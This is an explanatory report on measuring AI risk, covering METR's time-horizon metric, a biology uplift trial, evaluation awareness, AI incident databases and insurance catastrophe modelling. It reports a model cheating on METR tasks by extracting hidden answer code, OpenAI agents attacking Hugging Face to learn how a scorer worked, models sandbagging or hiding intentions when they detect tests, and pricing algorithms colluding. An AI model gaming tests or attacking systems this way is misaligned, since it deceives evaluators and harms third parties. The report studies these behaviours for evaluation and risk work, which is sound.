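METR's best-known score is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds, and the longest took 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Each model tried each task about eight times.

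Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time people need, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, doubling *t* from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same proportion as doubling it from four hours to eight.

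Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good example, although its results are from late 2025 and newer models do much better. On the original tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The slope and the chance of success on an eight-hour task follow in three steps:

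1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so *b* × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39.
2. The ratio 289/27 is about 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so *b* is about 0.41.
3. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 0.73 doublings past the 50% horizon, so *p* = 1/(1 + exp(0.41 × 0.73)), or about 43%.

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because this decline is gentle, the model was still unreliable on tasks much shorter than its headline figure. Extending the curve would put its 95% horizon at about two minutes, though Kwa and colleagues warn that they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates.

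The 43% could mean that the model has a 43% chance on every eight-hour task, or that it always completes 43% of them and never completes the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This matters because an attacker can try again. Ten independent attempts at 43% would almost certainly include a success, but retrying a task that the model always fails would achieve nothing.

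### When models outgrow the tasks

METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but by early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR can't find a model's upper limit without tasks the model fails. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed that the estimate was very noisy. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

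METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made the score even harder to interpret because METR's estimate depended mostly on how it counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
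| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these ways of scoring cheating a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success rewards skill at breaking the test, which may be relevant to hacking but is little evidence of whether the model can do research.

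METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about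 a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier ones, since doubling at that rate from 12 hours in February would give about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because people must be timed doing them. Four people attempting a 40-hour task would need 160 hours, or $24,000 at $150 an hour, and 50 such tasks would cost $1.2 million. In the original study, excluding the shortest tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so the cost could be twice that. METR can afford it because it has just raised $71 million in commitments. Time is the bigger constraint, since the new tasks may become too easy for models within a year. Estimating the human times instead of measuring them avoids the delay but makes the baseline less certain.

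### What an hour of human work means

Kwa and colleagues also timed people repairing METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results were in line with the contractors' times. A task that METR counts as two hours might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. METR accepts this and compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

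Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is too small and biased, and the tasks too contrived, for the results to be very informative. The complaint about the sample has some force, since METR has no valid human times for 29% of its current 228 tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. But an error that changed every human time by the same factor wouldn't affect the growth rate. If all the human times were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon about 13 months later than METR's chart implies, assuming horizons double every four months.

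Errors that vary with task length are a bigger problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a task takes people doubles. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

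Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results better than METR's did on tasks that hadn't been used to fit it. The correction mainly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily on tasks longer than 30 hours. If it levels off there, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in a model could look like a huge jump in its horizon.

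Witkin's complaint about contrived tasks is harder to answer. METR's older tasks have clear goals, a computer can score them, and few of them penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that this rate carries over to real work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. The data come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, but the data describe the work that the threat model is about.

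METR's newest tests partly support Naam's view. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need this kind of judgement to choose which experiments to run, so a model could excel at programming and still be unable to run a research programme.

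METR has also tried to measure the value of AI research work in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses.

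METR warned in its May review of Anthropic that research could become dangerously fast before AI fully automated it. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, a test for full automation would miss part of the danger, because a company's research could outpace its safety checks while people still chose every experiment.

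### A laboratory trial with novices

Time horizons measure what a model can do on its own. If the threat is a person who uses AI to make a biological weapon, evaluators need to know how much the AI adds to what that person could do anyway. An uplift trial measures this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing their results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety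 classifiers turned off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

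Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference could be chance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

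The trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps now. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. If the length of the METR software tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 13-fold in 15 months. Nobody has shown that AI's help with laboratory work improves that fast, but an upper limit measured in 2025 may not hold for models released since.

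Many participants also made limited use of the models. About 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which would require stronger models and experienced users.

The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers founded, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't have picked a more convenient one afterwards.

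### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it much as it would in ordinary use. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They asked 12 models to classify 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

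These scores show what models can recognise when asked. A model might not consider the question unprompted, or might notice and carry on as normal, so Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. That limit assumes the models answered honestly, but a model hiding its awareness would have a reason to answer falsely.

Models' awareness of being tested also takes several forms. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form was measured. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models that wrote that they suspected a capabilities test complied with requests more often than those that suspected a safety test, though both refused more often than models that mentioned no test. A developer could therefore make its models mention tests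 less often overall without fixing the problem for safety tests.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, this undermines reassuring results more than alarming ones. The model can pretend to be unable to write a working program, but it can't write one without having the ability. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is beside its results, so that readers can put less weight on good behaviour in an obvious test.

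METR also reads the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. It wants developers to avoid penalising bad intentions in that reasoning during training, because models might then learn to conceal them. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour and would probably notice anything worse. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

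This is sensible, but it makes a good result hard to recognise, because a model that had become honest could look the same as one that had become better at hiding. Catching clumsy cheating is also weak evidence that a company would catch careful deception. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

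### From capability to expected harm

Expected harm depends on how often people attempt something dangerous, how often safeguards stop them and how much damage a success would do, as well as on capability, so even an exact measure of capability wouldn't be an estimate of harm. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a dangerous project and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. On average, one would succeed every ten years. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, there would be one success about every seven years. If it also led ten times as many people to try, there would be more than one a year.

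Hong and colleagues' trial can't measure that last effect, because it recruited participants and paid them by the hour. Their finding that people with AI were more likely to start the tasks suggests the effect could matter. Evaluators would need other evidence to estimate it, such as records of how often users ask models for dangerous help.

When assessing the risk of loss of control, METR looks first at what a model can do, because a model without the ability to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its aims. METR expects this argument to weaken as models improve, and a model's tendencies to matter more.

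About two weeks after METR published its evaluation of Sol, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test's scorer worked. Sol was one of the models on the agents' message board. The attack wasn't a catastrophe, so it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion. But the cheating METR recorded in Sol was a better warning of the attack than any of the three time horizons. Testing one agent at a time also couldn't have shown how 1,200 agents would behave together.

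## How AI incidents are counted

An incident database could count the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined, as one incident. It would count a chatbot misleading one passenger about a refund the same way. Insurers and journalists often quote these databases' yearly totals as evidence that harm from AI is growing. The strength of that evidence depends on which incidents editors accept, how they separate one incident from the next, and how many they never hear about.

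### From a news story to an entry

Much of the public data comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a group called the Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out its rules. Suppose a newspaper reports that an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy and cost a passenger $600. The story would go through six steps:

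1. **Source.** Somebody submits the article, and the database stores its text, author and date as a "report".
2. **Inclusion.** An editor checks that the report describes a specific event, that the event did harm or nearly did, and that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without AI.
3. **Duplicates.** The editor searches for earlier reports of the same event. A second newspaper's story or the passenger's later lawsuit joins the existing incident and doesn't add to the count.
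4. **Record.** The editor writes a neutral summary of about 500 characters and lists the system, its developer, the company that deployed it and whoever was harmed.
5. **Classification and severity.** The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs all the reports on the incident through a language model, which sorts it by type of risk and cause. The model also rates its severity for ten types of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
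6. **Publication.** The AIID lists the incident with its reports, and MIT adds it to a set of interactive charts.

The AIID records allegations without deciding whether they are true. It also counts deliberate misuse, so a scam that uses a cloned voice qualifies even if the voice software worked as designed. It classifies a flaw that nobody has yet exploited as an "issue" rather than an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced that category after a backlog of such reports had built up.

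Editors still have to decide how many incidents a long episode contains. If the same scam hits 50 people, the guide allows one record for the whole campaign and separate records for individual cases when both are useful and well supported. The AI Incident Database also describes its criteria as a growing set, so editors in 2026 may accept a story that earlier editors would have rejected.

Severity ratings are less reliable than the count. Human editors couldn't keep up with classifying incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 incidents had been classified under the harm taxonomy on which MIT later based its severity scale. MIT's automated tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with AI research backgrounds independently rated ten incidents.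 Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The two reviewers then agreed on joint ratings, and MIT compared eight language models against them. Several models agreed with these ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, though the reviewers had agreed poorly on severity. Four of the eight did worse than chance when sorting incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. MIT rewrote the instructions until its best model matched the human standard, but it tested the new wording on the same ten incidents. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

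### Three databases, two sources

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a separate monitor. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its material into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public documents, mostly press reports, that people submit | Press reports | The AIID's reports |
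| What it includes | Specific events in which AI allegedly did harm or nearly did | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to harm | Incidents that the AIID has accepted |
| Who runs it | The Responsible AI Collaborative | An intergovernmental organisation | A university research project, with software from Arcola AI |

MIT's tracker reclassifies incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), so it can't be used to confirm a trend in that database. The OECD's monitor collects incidents separately, but it also relies on the press, so both the AIID's and the OECD's counts would rise if journalists became much more interested in AI.

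The OECD's paper tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can be misleading. If privacy accounted for 30 of 100 stories one year and 45 of 300 the next, its share would halve even though the number of privacy stories rose by half.

The choice of source also affects which harms look most common. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) found that misinformation dominated incident reports, while US lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property. People who believed a fake video usually lack the lawyers and clear claim for damages that copyright holders have.

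### What the totals show

MIT recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial that IT-Online covered. The annual count grew by a factor of 2.5 in two years, though growth slowed from 72% in 2024 to 48% in 2025.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. He estimated annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Over five years, a count would grow 3.7-fold at the lower rate and 11-fold at the higher one.

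None of these figures measures how often AI use causes harm. Many more people used AI in 2025 than in 2023, so there would have been more incidents even if the systems had been equally safe. Journalists also paid more attention to AI, and the databases widened their coverage. Eling cautions against reading his growth rates as estimates of insured losses.

Comparisons within a database also need care. In the OECD's data, Eling found physical harm more than twice as often where no human supervised the system as where humans fully supervised it. Supervision may well help, but the difference may also reflect the kinds of system being compared. A self-driving car, for example, is more able to injure someone than a supervised tool for drafting letters.

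### Dividing incidents by use

Aviation has a better measure, deaths per passenger-mile, which accounts for the growth in flying. That rate has fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database.

A made-up example shows how the same calculation would work for AI. In the first year, people use AI for 10 million tasks and a database records 100 incidents, or 10 per million tasks. Two years later, they use it for 50 million tasks and the database records 250 incidents, or 5 per million. The recorded rate has halved because use grew fivefold while recorded incidents grew 2.5-fold.

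Now suppose the database caught only 40% of incidents in the first year. There were really 250, or 25 per million tasks. Whether AI has become safer depends on the share the database catches in the later year:

| Share caught in the later year | True number of incidents | True rate per million tasks | Change since the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 313 | About 6 | Down by three quarters |
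| 40% | 625 | 12.5 | Halved |
| 20% | 1,250 | 25 | None |
| 10% | 2,500 | 50 | Doubled |

A database that misses 60% of incidents every year still shows the correct trend. But if the share it records falls by half, the count can also fall by half without any drop in actual incidents.

Trout and colleagues tried to calculate a real ratio of this kind for frontier AI from 2023 to 2025. Their incident index combines four series:

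- incidents in the AIID that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine complaints received under an EU law on online services, its own moderation actions and its reports to a US child-protection centre
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which they found 173 filed in those three years

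The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the tokens that providers processed, and business spending on model access. It counts business spending twice because the other four series mostly reflect consumers. The stated method was to set each series to 1 in 2023 and take the average.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by about 80%.

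Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn to check that no single source was responsible for the result. The 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% of its 2023 level without ChatGPT's users to 30.9% without the AIID. They also removed every possible pair, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. It rose sharply when they removed both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left the two companies' own disclosures. The incident index then jumped to 145.8, which Trout and colleagues attribute to missing data for 2023. They are probably right, but the result still depends on including at least one of the two series most affected by publicity and people's willingness to sue.

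Some of the published figures also don't fit the stated method. Removing one of four equally weighted series can raise their average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to about 5.03, but Trout and colleagues report 5.94 without the AIID. This is probably because some series have no 2023 value and the calculation treated them in a way that the appendix doesn't explain. The exact figure of 80% therefore deserves little weight, though the direction of the result may still hold, since AIID incidents roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled while business spending grew 25-fold.

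Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy. This is the larger problem, and removing series can't detect it because it could affect several of them at once. It could explain the whole fall in the ratio only if the share of incidents that the index captures had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level. A drop that large could happen if newspapers have limited room for stories about AI failures. If they had room for only twice as many as in 2023, the AIID's count would have doubled whether or not AI had become safer.

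At OpenAI, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by only about 12% in a year, whereas the main ratio's fall, if spread evenly, was about 56% a year. But OpenAI's figures also rise when it gets better at catching misuse, so they can't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

Even an accurate ratio would count a wrong refund the same as a death. Trout and colleagues accept that it doesn't measure the size or distribution of losses, and that three yearly data points are too few to establish a statistically significant trend. They call the result "directional but not definitive", which seems fair for the claim that *recorded* incidents are growing more slowly than use. The ratio is much weaker evidence that AI is becoming safer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared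 for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures regard the wider report's warnings as overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. That complaint doesn't neatly fit the ratio, which is reassuring, but AIUC also gains if insurers come to believe that AI is insurable.

### The failures nobody reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts a near miss when something outside the AI system prevents the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a transfer, but generally not when a built-in safeguard prevents it. If an AI agent tried to send $2 million to the wrong account and a payment limit blocked it, the AIID would usually leave the event out. The event would also be unlikely to become public, because nobody would have lost money and the company would have no reason to announce it.

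That rule makes sense for a record of harm, but it discards evidence that is useful for loss control. An engineer would want to know how often the payment limit was the only safeguard that worked.

Other failures cause losses but stay private. An agent can produce plausible wrong answers for months before its owner notices. Injured customers often settle out of court. When an insurer pays, it may record the loss as a cyber, product liability or crime claim, with no mention of AI. IT-Online reports that Allianz found confirmed AI claims wouldn't rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, and that its managers believe most of the exposure is hidden. Allianz has some interest in that belief because it sells commercial insurance, but misclassified claims do leave a gap in the data.

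Public reports of AI incidents are a poor substitute for data on insurance claims. Analysts at Verisk, a company that supplies data to insurers, estimated that about 77% of AI incidents reported in 2025 could have had some effect on insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026). The estimate doesn't measure how many of those incidents led to a claim or a payment.

Fear of lawsuits also made companies reluctant to share information about data breaches, according to a panel discussion on AI insurance described by techUK (2026), a British technology trade association.

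### Three ways to collect what is missing

A confidential voluntary system would let employees and companies report mistakes and near misses without being named, as pilots do in aviation. CSIS wants a federal AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods and standards. It calls the database the cheapest of its four proposals and says the other three depend on it, because insurers need to know how often losses happen and how large they are. Trout and colleagues would also accept reports from individual employees, who may know about failures that their company does not want to disclose.

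Voluntary reports are useful for learning how things go wrong but, like the aviation reports, can't be used to measure how often. A voluntary system alone therefore wouldn't give insurers the incident frequencies that CSIS wants.

**A database shared by insurers** would contain details that press reports lack, such as the size of the loss, the model involved, the cause and the agent's logs. It would also make a claim rate easier to calculate, because insurers know how many policies they have sold. Trout and colleagues point out that antitrust law doesn't prevent US insurers from pooling claims data, so the main obstacle is their reluctance to help competitors. The database would still miss failures that produced no claim. It would miss more as insurers excluded AI from their policies, because customers without cover have little reason to tell an insurer about a loss.

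**Compulsory disclosure** is the only one of the three that can get information from a company determined not to share it. Trout and colleagues cite US rules on reporting cyberattacks to investors as a model. The EU's AI Act already contains reporting requirements for serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators, which makes it less useful to insurers and researchers.

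Trout and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers will never volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation, but their recommendation covers only severe incidents. The blocked $2 million payment would probably stay secret under such a rule. A law could instead require companies to report when a single remaining safeguard prevented a severe loss, though companies would then have to agree on what counts as the last safeguard.

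*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with a standard classification and an agency to investigate incidents. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting goals. For example, an analyst who wants to learn from a failure may get a fuller account by promising not to name the company, but a regulator needs the name to punish it.

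### Cost, reputation and lawsuits

Reporting incidents takes time, and a small firm that uses someone else's model may not know why it failed. Reviewers of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raised this problem and noted that many industries already have their own reporting systems. The proposed compromise is for an AI incident reporting system to collect only general kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, and leave the medical or financial details to existing systems. Language models can turn an unstructured account into a structured record, which reduces the work but adds the classification errors that MIT found.

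Companies also worry about their reputations. Trout and colleagues reply that removing names and combining reports is a solvable engineering problem, and that much AI incident data should be less sensitive than data about cyberattacks. These measures work better for the thousands of firms that use AI than for the few that build the leading models. If a report describes a failure in a widely used model during a certain week, customers may easily guess the provider. Delaying publication and grouping similar incidents would help, but the delay would also slow warnings.

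Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a frank account of a mistake can help somebody sue. Congress could stop courts from using a confidential report as evidence, but the protection should cover only the report itself and not the underlying facts. Otherwise, a company could withhold a damaging log from victims by including it in a report. Compulsory disclosure would also remove the disadvantage honest companies face when their competitors keep quiet, though it wouldn't protect any of them from being sued.

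### What a complete count would miss

Suppose all these systems worked and a perfect database recorded 1,000 AI incidents a year with an average loss of $100,000, or $100 million in total. Suppose also that each year there was a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe costing $50 billion. The expected cost of the catastrophe would be $500 million a year, five times the recorded losses. Yet there would be a 90% chance that ten years of records included no such catastrophe.

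Ordinary incidents wouldn't fill this gap, because their causes may have little in common with those of a catastrophe. A provider could halve the number of times its model invents a refund, while its next model became much better at helping somebody make a biological weapon. Near misses are more informative, since they can reveal a route to disaster that nobody had considered. But they can't show how often the remaining safeguards would fail, especially if those safeguards have never been seriously tested. To estimate losses from a catastrophe, insurers have to model events that haven't happened.

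## How losses that strike many firms at once are modelled

Insurers usually use a catastrophe model to estimate the cost of disasters that haven't happened. To price hurricane cover in Florida, for example, a modelling firm simulates thousands of years of storms and runs each storm over a map of insured houses. The same method could work for AI. Insurers have a fairly good list of events that could hit many firms at once, but they know much less about how likely each event is and which firms it would hit.

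### What the firms have in common

Trout and colleagues describe six main sources of accumulation risk.

| Source | How one cause reaches many firms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A bad update, an outage or the retirement of a model affects every product that uses it | OpenAI's overly agreeable GPT-4o |
| Cloud host | An outage stops agents whichever model they run | Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on |
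| Shared application or tool | A bug in one vendor's product exposes all of its customers | A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which could have leaked customer records |
| Weakness common to the technology | The same attack works on many models or agents | Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent |
| Court ruling or new law | Every company that deploys AI becomes liable for more | A ruling that widens the duty of care |
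| Interaction among agents | Agents react to each other in ways that amplify a fault | The loop that kept reviving Bing Chat's "evil" character |

These sources overlap, so a firm that keeps a backup model from a second provider may still lose both if they run in the same data centre. Legal risk has a precedent in the 1980s, when US liability insurance nearly collapsed, partly because insurers failed to predict changes in legal doctrine.

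Attacks on common weaknesses have so far been demonstrations by researchers. Trout and colleagues know of none that lasted or caused a major loss. They argue that rapid patching helps because developers rebuild the software every few months, so a hazard is less likely to build up unnoticed for decades, as asbestos did. But each rebuild can also introduce a new shared fault.

A new model can also raise losses without being faulty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. If criminals had a model like that, even firms that had never bought AI could suffer more attacks. An insurer that tracked only its customers' use of AI would miss this risk.

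### Agents that fail together

Interaction among agents is the hardest source to model, because every agent may be working as its owner intended. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide such failures into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. For example, two agents that manage a hospital's supplies might each assume that the other has reordered a drug.
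- **Conflict** is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Purchasing agents for rival hospitals might all hoard the drug when it becomes scarce, which would make the shortage worse.
- **Collusion** is cooperation where people want competition, such as when sellers' agents keep the price of the drug high.

Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which the economist Emilio Calvano and his co-authors had simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each algorithm was rewarded only for its own profit. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, and then prices gradually rose again.

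This experiment shows that collusion can emerge without anyone planning it. It is weak evidence of how often AI agents would collude in real markets, because the algorithms were much simpler than today's agents and trained against each other for a very large number of rounds. Testing one pricing algorithm on its own would have missed the collusion, because it would have shown only that the algorithm tried to make a profit, as its owner wanted.

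Better alignment wouldn't prevent every failure either. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can be perfectly loyal to their owners and still come into conflict if the owners' interests differ. Small errors that would be tolerable in one agent can also compound as they pass through a network. Similarly, in the 2008 mortgage crisis, falling prices forced banks to sell assets, and the sales pushed prices down further and forced more banks to sell.

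An evaluator could test for these failures by putting several hundred agents in a simulated market, giving one of them a malicious instruction and counting how many others follow it. Repeating the test with different models and different connections between agents would show which arrangements limit the damage. But evaluators couldn't test every combination of agents, because ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form almost 500,000, even before counting larger groups.

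The simulation may also be unrealistic. Hammond and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare such tests with real deployments, where agents belong to different companies and adapt to one another. Trout and colleagues think it is too early even to speculate about how often such failures will happen or how much they will cost.

### From an event to a probable maximum loss

A failure at a model provider is easier to model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and 3,000 of them use the same provider. A catastrophe model of that provider's failure would take five steps:

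1. The modeller defines the event precisely, such as an update that makes agents approve improper payments for at least 12 hours. Nobody can estimate the frequency of something as vague as "an AI failure".
2. The modeller maps who is exposed. Here it is the 3,000 firms that use the provider.
3. The modeller estimates the damage. In this example each affected firm loses $1 million, but a real model would allow for the size of each firm, its safeguards and the limits of its policy.
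4. A computer simulates many years, say 10,000. For each year it draws at random whether the provider fails and which firms have unrelated failures of their own, then adds up the losses.
5. The modeller ranks the years from worst to best and reads off the probable maximum loss. The loss that the insurer should expect to exceed once in 250 years is roughly the 40th worst of the 10,000.

If there is no shared failure and each of 10,000 firms has an independent 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, the expected annual loss is $100 million. The number of firms that suffer a loss has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 9.95. On a normal approximation, the 1-in-250-year loss is 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, or about $126 million.

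If each firm's independent chance of failure is lowered to 0.7%, and there is also a 1% chance that the provider fails and hits all 3,000 of its customers, the expected loss is almost unchanged. On average, independent failures cost $70 million a year and provider failures cost $30 million. The total is slightly under $100 million because a firm that would have failed anyway loses its $1 million only once. But the provider fails in about 100 of the 10,000 simulated years, so the 40th worst year is one of them. In that year the provider's customers lose $3 billion and the other 7,000 firms lose about $50 million, so the total is about $3.05 billion.

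| Cause of losses | Expected yearly loss | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-250-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only (1% per firm) | $100 million | About $120 million | About $126 million |
| Independent failures (0.7%) and a 1% chance of provider failure | Just under $100 million | About $90 million | About $3.05 billion |
| Independent failures (0.7%) and a 0.3% chance of provider failure | About $79 million | About $88 million | Just under $100 million |

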